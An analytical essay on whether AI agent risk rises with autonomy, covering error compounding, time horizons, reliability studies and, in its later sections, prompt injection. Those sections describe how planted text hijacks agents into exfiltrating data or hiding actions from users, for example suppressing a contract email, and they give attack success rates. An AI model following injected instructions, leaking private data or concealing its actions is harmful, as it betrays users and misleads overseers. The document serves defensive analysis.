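If every factor is above zero, more autonomy has to mean more expected harm when at least one factor rises and none falls, because every ratio on the right is then at least 1 and at least one is greater than 1. If one factor falls while others rise, the result depends on the sizes of the changes. For example, when the agent takes twice as many actions and the other factors stay the same, expected harm still falls if the share of uncaught errors drops by more than half.

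Removing some approvals can reduce the share of errors that go uncaught, as an invented example shows. An agent at the kitchenware shop takes 100 actions, 2% of them are wrong, and each uncaught error costs £100. If nobody reviews the actions, the expected loss is £200. If an employee reviews all 100, she gets tired because the work is dull and catches only 30% of the errors, so the expected loss is £140. The shop then asks her to review only the ten actions that its software flags as suspicious. Those ten contain 80% of the errors, and she catches 90% of those errors because she has time to look properly. That is 72% of all the errors, so the expected loss is £56.

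| Arrangement | Actions without review | Share of all errors caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee reviews everything | 0 | 30% | £140 |
| Employee reviews ten flagged actions | 90 | 72% | £56 |
| No review | 100 | 0% | £200 |

The agent's autonomy increases with each row, but the expected loss first falls by £84 and then rises by £144. It falls at first because the employee has limited attention, and the shop uses it better when it asks her to check less.

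The dip is not guaranteed, even in the example. If the employee could catch more than 72% of errors while reviewing everything, full review would be safer than flagging. If the employee catches 90% of the errors in flagged actions, those actions must contain more than a third of all errors for flagging to be safer than having a tired employee review everything. Ten actions picked at random would contain about 10% of the errors, for an expected loss of £182. If the agent has to do the flagging itself, it may not recognise its own mistakes. Feng and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

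Rare disasters can also remove the dip. In the shop example, there might also be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent attaches the whole customer database to an ordinary-looking reply, at a cost of £100,000. The software would never flag that email. A person reading it would probably notice, so the example assumes that even the tired reviewer catches it 90% of the time. This adds £10 to the expected loss under full review and £100 under flagged review, bringing the totals to £150 and £156. Full review is now slightly safer because of an event that most shops would never see, so a company that measured only everyday mistakes would wrongly conclude that flagged review is safer.

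The error rate can also fall as autonomy increases. Feng and colleagues point out that when information is too complex for users to follow, their involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Acting too late should also count as an error, because otherwise an airbag that waited for approval before inflating would be counted as error-free.

The loss per error is more complicated. Feng and colleagues suggest that developing level-five agents may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. That would reduce the loss by limiting what the agent can reach, which is a change in permissions rather than in autonomy. The same environment would also make a less autonomous agent safer.

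A more autonomous agent usually takes more actions, because it gets through more work when it doesn't wait for people. If expected harm per action halves while the agent takes three times as many actions, total expected harm goes up by half. For the people who get hurt, risk has risen. A shop using the agent might answer that it also served three times as many customers, and that the fair comparison is harm for the same amount of work. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they can give opposite answers about whether more autonomy means more risk.

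### At every step, on average, or at the top

The claim that risk rises with autonomy could mean that risk rises at every step, rises on average, or jumps at the highest level. Mitchell and colleagues don't separate these readings, and different parts of their paper support different ones.

The paper's statement that "more risks to people arise" as users give up more control sounds like a claim about every increase in autonomy, which is the boldest reading and the easiest to refute. That reading also fits poorly with the paper's view that how well semi-autonomous systems balance risk and benefit depends on the complexity of the task and the nature of human involvement, as well as on the degree of autonomy. If the nature of human involvement matters separately, better involvement could make up for less of it, as happens when the shop switches to flagged review.

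The claim about averages is weaker than it looks. On a five-level scale, the average change in risk per step is

$$\frac{(R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) + (R_4 - R_3) + (R_5 - R_4)}{4} = \frac{R_5 - R_1}{4}$$

When we average the changes from one level to the next, the middle levels cancel out, so risk rises on average whenever the top level is riskier than the bottom one. In the invented Shop B, expected harm went £3, £2, £4, £7, £15, an average rise of £3 per step despite the dip at level two. It is more useful to average over many uses of agents and ask whether an extra step of autonomy usually increases risk, but the answer depends on which uses we include and how heavily we weight each one. A sample of mostly simple refunds may give a very different result from one of mostly bank transfers.

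The recommendation against full autonomy requires only that risk jump at the highest level, and the paper gives a specific reason to expect that. In their discussion of security, Mitchell and colleagues say that at the first four levels developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code, so it can create security breaches that its developers didn't foresee. In terms of the formula, more errors go uncaught because nobody knew to look for them, and developers no longer limit the loss per error.

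This is a good argument, although it is persuasive partly because it uses the stricter definition of full autonomy. If a developer sets a limit that the agent's code can't bypass, the agent becomes less dangerous, but it is also harder to call fully autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly call full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited and aligned with what people want.

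On the user-role scale, the last step is from a user who approves consequential actions to one who can only watch and switch the agent off, and the increase in risk could be very small. Feng and colleagues describe a level-five agent that can earn money on its own and a level-four agent that needs a simple approval to do the same. A safety test that only measures whether each agent succeeds alone would rate the level-five agent as more dangerous. But if the user clicks "approve" every time, the risks are similar, so the last step matters most when the user does refuse some actions.

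### Schemes that score autonomy as a risk

Some organisations have started to score these risks numerically. OWASP, the security non-profit, publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The method starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rate the severity of software flaws, and adjusts for ten "risk amplification factors", features of agents that can make the same flaw more damaging.

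Autonomy is one of the ten factors. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, explains that each factor scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The autonomy score depends on whether the agent can act without human verification, and a fully autonomous agent scores 1. The justification is what OWASP calls the "amplification principle". Autonomy acts as a "force multiplier" on the harm from a flaw it didn't create, because the agent can carry out damaging actions before anyone checks them.

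Letting autonomy only amplify a score makes sense for a system that rates security flaws, because once an attacker has found a flaw, an agent that needs approval gives someone a chance to stop the attack. But security flaws account for only part of expected harm. The score leaves out the mistakes that tired employees make and a more autonomous agent might avoid. It also can't serve as evidence that risk rises with autonomy, because it is designed so that raising autonomy with everything else fixed can never lower it.

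The three-point scale has another problem, which OWASP acknowledges in a caveat about "ordinal" and "interval" scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like first, second and third in a race, while an interval scale also gives the distances between places. The even spacing of 0, 0.5 and 1 makes it look as if going from no autonomy to partial autonomy adds as much risk as going from partial to full. That is wrong if risk jumps at the top of the scale. In the shop example, moving from full review to flagged review even made the agent safer.

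OWASP's practical advice is less rigid than a score for autonomy might suggest. The system includes a "mitigation factor", and OWASP lists as one weakness a lack of monitoring that can detect risky actions and pause the agent until a person has verified them. A company that adds such monitoring would work much like the shop that flags ten actions out of 100. The agent would do most things alone, and people would check the cases that seem to need it.

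AI companies' safety policies have used autonomy differently. According to Feng and colleagues, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy classed models with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind based some of their risk thresholds on whether a model could complete certain multi-step tasks on its own. These thresholds measure what a model can do alone, whether or not anyone lets it. They are useful to a company deciding how carefully to guard a new model, but little help in estimating how much risk a customer adds by removing an approval step.

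Measured results could eventually replace these judgements, but the existing tests don't yet agree with each other. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 sets of safety tests for AI agents. They describe loss of human oversight as "a risk that scales with the degree of autonomy granted", but this is part of how they define a category of risk, and they don't measure it. They also ran twelve models through four of the sets and compared the rankings. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the rankings scored 0.10, which is no better than chance, so which model looked safest depended on the test. Until the tests agree, measuring error rates, catch rates and losses separately is probably more informative than looking for one number that combines them.

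## Accuracy: how errors build up over unsupervised steps

Mitchell and colleagues expect "cascading errors" from multi-step agents. If nobody checks the agent's work between steps, it builds on its mistakes, and a small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole task.

### The arithmetic of a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the result of one step has no effect on the next, and a single error spoils the task. The agent gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability

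$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

By the same formula, success falls to a chosen rate $s$ after $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy a task of 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests hide how much models are improving.

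Now suppose an employee looks at the work after every ten steps, and has the agent redo those ten if she spots an error. At 99% per step, each block of ten comes out right about 90% of the time. How much she helps depends on how many of the faulty blocks she catches:

| Faulty blocks she catches | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
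| All | 100% |

If she catches 90% of the faulty blocks, her checks improve the final result as much as a model with a tenth of the errors would. The cost is small, since the agent needs about 109 steps on average instead of 100. (This assumes that she never rejects good work and that the agent is no more likely to fail on a second attempt.)

In theory, a single check at the end is nearly as good. If she catches 90% of the faulty results and the agent starts again each time, 85% of the results she accepts are right, although the agent now needs about 233 steps. But this only works for tasks such as a written report, where nothing leaves the shop until she has read it. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong customer at step 12, the money has gone by the time she checks.

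### Errors that cause errors, and errors that agents repair

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that agents never fix their mistakes. Neither is quite true. The first assumption makes the formula underestimate errors, and the second makes it overestimate them.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task simple enough for small models. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

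The models got worse at individual steps as they went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just one early mistake carried forward. They then changed the number of errors in the record of earlier turns, and the more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, and after a page of wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Larger models were much more accurate with long records, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

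The effect did not appear in the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the $p^n$ formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 additions.

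Adding up numbers is much simpler than handling refunds, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans might work. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping. The effect seems to depend on how developers train a model and what they leave in its record, so it isn't a fixed consequence of autonomy.

Agents can also repair their own errors, which the formula ignores. If the kitchenware shop's agent mistypes an order number, the database finds no such order, and the agent tries again. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs four out of five. Only 0.2% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 82%. The errors that remain are those that trigger no warning, such as a refund of £43 instead of £34, which the payment system would accept.

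### Time horizons and half-lives

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long they take people. METR reasons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%.

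METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

Horizons shrink quickly when users want more reliability. In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would then be

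$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$, the half-life, is the 50% horizon. This is the $p^n$ formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also predicts that the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, which is less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

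People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the figures mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

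### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

If the failure rate falls during a task, the later unsupervised stretches add less risk than the early ones, and a supervisor should spend her time near the start. If it rises, she should check more often as the task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows for either:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that this persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026.

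The average failure rate per minute across many tasks can fall over time even if no single task gets safer. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the average starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, so the tasks still running are mostly easy and the average is about 1.5%.

METR's own results suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

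Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish them, under certain assumptions. Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's repeated runs that any model's failure rate falls during a task. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where those signs disappeared for tasks that METR had timed with people rather than estimated. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which nobody can check with these data.

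Ord's original model remains a reasonable first guess near an AI agent's 50% horizon. It is much less useful at the higher reliability most businesses need. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord reports that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as METR's.

### The limits of METR's measurements

In a January note, METR (2026) explains why it can't measure 99% horizons directly. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

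Long horizons are hard to measure too. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the best models can solve too many of its tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect the results more as models approach the top of the scale. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

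On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that evaluates public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

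This matters for unsupervised work because METR's earlier tasks all had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a company's own tasks often have neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from internal data released by OpenAI and Google that agents' 80% horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

Even on METR's tasks, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A user who lets an agent run ten times longer because its horizon has grown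 tenfold may be relying on a smaller improvement than it seems.

### Accuracy has improved faster than consistency

An average success rate of 90% could describe two different agents. One always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. The other has a 90% chance of succeeding on every request, so it might handle a refund request correctly today and get an identical one wrong tomorrow. A shop can learn which requests to keep away from the first agent, but this doesn't work for the second, which could fail on any request.

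Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of tests. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and they used the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency $\hat{p}$, its consistency on that task is

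$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The predictable agent above would score 1, and the unpredictable one 0.64.

Consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues combined it with measures of how well agents cope with disruptions and how well their stated confidence matches their results. This overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Many models still did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one.

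Two sets of tests are a narrow sample of what agents do, and running the same model in a different program might have produced different results. A perfect score for consistency isn't always good, since even an agent that fails every time gets one. But the findings are a reason not to use average accuracy to decide how long an agent can work alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful when a person approves its output, but unacceptable when that output takes effect immediately.

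### Better models and longer runs

A better model makes fewer errors at a given level of autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about giving the same model more control. In practice, the model and its level of control may change together, because users who see fewer mistakes may let the agent work longer before they check.

Suppose the shop replaces a model that gets 1% of steps wrong with one that gets 0.1% wrong. Over 1,000 steps of work, with the simple formula and a run that counts as spoiled if it contains any error, the results are:

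| Model | Steps between checks | Spoiled runs | Steps in spoiled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 1% errors | 10 | 9.6 | 96 |
| New, 0.1% errors | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| New, 0.1% errors | 100 | 1.0 | 95 |
| New, 0.1% errors | 200 | 0.9 | 181 |

The new model makes a tenth as many errors however often the shop checks, so if the only damage is the error itself, such as a wrong amount in one refund, the shop is better off in every row. But if later steps build on the error, longer runs between checks can cancel the gain. With 100 steps between checks, the shop spoils as much work as it did with the old model, and with 200 it spoils nearly twice as much.

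A longer time horizon likewise doesn't lower the failure rate if users assign longer tasks to match. A user who always gives an agent tasks at its 50% horizon will see half of them fail, whether the horizon is one hour or sixteen. The sixteen-hour failures will also waste more work and may take longer to fix. How much of this happens depends on how often people still interrupt their agents as they come to trust them.

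For a fixed model, the formula supports Mitchell and colleagues, since $p^n$ falls with every unsupervised step. But it leaves out the errors people would make doing the same work. People in METR's tests also failed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, although they had less background than an employee who knows the job.

### Wrong results and harmful results

An agent can get a wrong result without harming anyone. When it fails one of METR's programming tasks, for example, nobody outside the test is worse off. At the shop, a typo in an email and a refund to a stranger are both errors, but only the refund costs the shop money. An agent can also do harm while getting the right result, for instance by paying a refund correctly but sending the customer's details to somebody else.

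To separate the two, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the full record of each τ-bench run for violations such as wrong charges and missed identity checks. Like the expected-harm formula, their safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. So on these tasks harmful behaviour fell as accuracy rose, even though consistency lagged behind. Rabanser and colleagues still keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

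The harm from an error also depends on what the agent does next. An agent that gives up at step 12 and one that confidently carries on and makes a bad payment at step 80 have both failed the task, but the second may do much more damage. To stop in time, an agent has to recognise when its work is probably wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to this by asking agents, after each task, how confident they were. On the customer-service tasks, recent models had generally become better at reporting more confidence when they had succeeded than when they had failed. On GAIA's more open-ended tasks, they had not noticeably improved, and some of the newest were worse.

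## Security and privacy: who can steer an agent and what it can reach

When an agent makes a mistake by accident, the amount of damage depends partly on luck, but an attacker who can steer the agent will target the most valuable thing the agent can reach. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction.

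Mitchell and colleagues rate both security and privacy as risks that rise with autonomy. Each rating combines how easily an outsider can steer an agent with how much the agent can reach. Autonomy could affect one of these factors without affecting the other.

### How a prompt injection works

In OWASP's example of mailbox theft, an assistant obeys hidden instructions in an email, an attack called prompt injection. It works because the harness joins the user's instructions and the email into one long text for the model. The model has learned to follow instructions, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's sentences from a stranger's. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has access to the mailbox.

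Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. They can't do the same with current language models, which take in both as a single stream of text. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user gets a model to break its maker's rules.

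### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. The attacker can use that text to instruct the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

It is easy to meet all three conditions by accident. Willison's example is a connector that links AI models to GitHub, where programmers store code. Through this one tool, an agent could read public problem reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it had read. An agent may also be able to pass data to an outsider just by loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click. Users who combine tools from several companies can create this risk themselves, and none of those companies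 is in a position to stop them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

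The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers damage as well as data theft. For example, an attacker could get the shop's agent to pay him a refund without any private data leaving the shop.

Meta applies the rule to three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Property Meta restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | Changing things and communicating | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
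| Web research assistant | Private data | The browser runs in a sealed environment without the user's logins |
| Internal coder | Untrustworthy input | The system filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

The internal coder writes and runs code on a company's live systems with as little human intervention as possible. It is at level five under the looser definition and is probably the most autonomous of the three. Meta still considers it acceptable because outsiders cannot give it text. The travel assistant needs a person's confirmation because it has the other two properties.

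Under this rule, supervision is one of several ways to prevent an attacker's text from leading to harm, and a developer who uses another way can do without supervision. Meta prohibits an agent from operating autonomously, and requires supervision or some other reliable check, only when the agent needs all three properties in the same session.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does nothing about an agent's own mistakes. The internal coder could still delete a database by accident. A user may also confirm a warning without reading it, and filtering by author fails if a trusted colleague pastes in text from outside.

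### How often attacks succeed

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the US government's AI centre published in January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff gave agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking systems, and planted attacks in the data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with their British counterparts to develop attacks against this particular model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that had not been used to develop it. The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected its resistance to attacks already in circulation.

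CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks individually, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, which used models from late 2025. In a competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, an agent sorting email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

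Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and could easily have been chance. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers usually lack, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. The competition did not cover attackers who adapt to an agent's replies over several turns.

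These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were used, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. The last three rows come from a separate test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
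| Selected attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| One "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Up to ten such attempts | 33.6% |
| Up to 100 such attempts | 63% |

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Repetition still helps attackers a great deal, but the measured figure is much lower, probably because some situations are easy to exploit while attacks almost always fail in others. METR's curves reflect a similar mixture of easy and hard tasks.

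Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Anthropic showing that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and between 20.0% and 43.9% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. Schneier accepts the progress but still thinks complete prevention is impossible in general.

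Anthropic has an interest in reporting low failure rates, while firms that sell protection have an interest in reporting high ones. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), published by the security company Alice, tested eight leading models in 147 workplace scenarios and found that every model failed in most of them. Without access to the attacks, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's comes from harder scenarios.

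The software around the model also greatly affects how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Anthropic's safeguards cut the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. They worked much better for a browser agent running on Opus 4.8, where VentureBeat reports a drop from about 31% to 0.5%.

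None of these tests gave the same agent more autonomy while keeping everything else fixed. They show that the model, the setting and the safeguards all affect how easily an outsider can steer an agent, but not how much autonomy adds to that risk. An employee who reads the shop's email can also fall for a fraudulent message, but CAISI's tests and the competition had no human comparison to measure how often that happens.

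### Small success rates and large inboxes

Even a low success rate can matter for an agent that reads a lot. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 emails a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack. At the competition's rates, one attack would succeed every 40 days against Opus 4.5 and every two to three days against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably do worse than the competitors, but most would need to succeed only once.

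A long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that an agent can withstand more skilled attackers. In June 2026, after about 6,000 attempts failed in a test, Willison (2026) wrote that training seemed to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against using agents where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the chance that the next similar attempt succeeds is almost certainly below 0.05%. That limit applies only to attackers of the same skill, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from bringing in better ones.

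### Oversharing without an attacker

Private information can also reach the wrong person when nobody is trying to steal it. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may share confidential information even when the people who set its goals acted in good faith. Li and colleagues distinguish theft from unintended data exposure, in which the agent puts sensitive information into a message, a log or a request to another program without detecting the problem.

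Suppose a customer tells the shop she needs a new kettle by Friday because she is at home after an operation. The agent asks the courier for faster delivery and mentions the operation to explain the hurry. It was allowed to read her email and write to the courier, and the courier needed her address but did not need to know about her health.

Most defences against theft would not prevent this. Meta's rule lets an agent with private data and outside input send email freely to trusted recipients, including the courier. Narrower permissions don't help much either, since the agent has to read the customer's email to do its job. The mistake is in what the agent passed on, so having a person read its messages before they go out may be the best protection.

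This gives autonomy a more direct role than it has in theft, though the risk still need not rise at every step. For example, employees might include something they shouldn't in 2% of the messages they write themselves, while the agent does so in 3%. If the agent wrote the drafts and an employee caught half of these slips in review, the rate would fall to 1.5%. If the shop then dropped the review, the rate would double to 3%.

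A fair test would give an agent private details that its task doesn't require and count how often they appear in its messages, with and without review. Li and colleagues found that safety tests for agents focus on external dangers, so there is probably less evidence on accidental disclosure than on hijacking. They also describe leaks between contexts, where information from one user's session becomes available in another. This can happen when an agent serves many customers and keeps a memory of them, but not when an assistant starts afresh with each request.

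### Does exposure follow autonomy or permissions?

Two systems sit at opposite ends of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The first, at level one, is a one-step assistant with access to a whole mailbox. A program collects the user's recent email, the model summarizes it, and the user reads the summary. The second is an agent that writes and runs code for days without supervision, in a sealed environment with invented data and no internet connection.

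The assistant is far less autonomous than the sealed agent but far more exposed, because it has private data and reads messages from strangers. If its summary can contain an image or a link that leads to an outside address, the data can also get out. Willison's list of products in which he had seen this kind of data theft goes back to ChatGPT in April 2023 and Google Bard in November 2023, when both were mainly chatbots. The companies quickly fixed almost all of the flaws on his list, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which did not make the systems any less autonomous. An attacker could also plant instructions in the sealed agent's files, but no data would leave as long as the agent stayed sealed.

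That comparison changes permissions and autonomy together, so it can't isolate the effect of autonomy. Now keep the permissions fixed. Say an attack gets the agent to attempt a theft 2% of the time, a successful theft costs £50,000, and a user who must approve each outgoing message stops 80% of the thefts. The expected loss per attack is:

| | Agent with mailbox and outside email | Agent in a sealed environment |
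|---|---|---|
| User approves each message | £200 | £0 |
| Agent sends messages alone | £1,000 | £0 |

Removing the approval multiplies the loss by five in the first column and changes nothing in the second. The agent's permissions determine the maximum loss, while its autonomy affects how much of that loss a person can prevent. The 80% figure assumes that the user sees the actual message and its recipient. If she sees only the agent's account of what it did, an attack like those in the competition could get past her every time.

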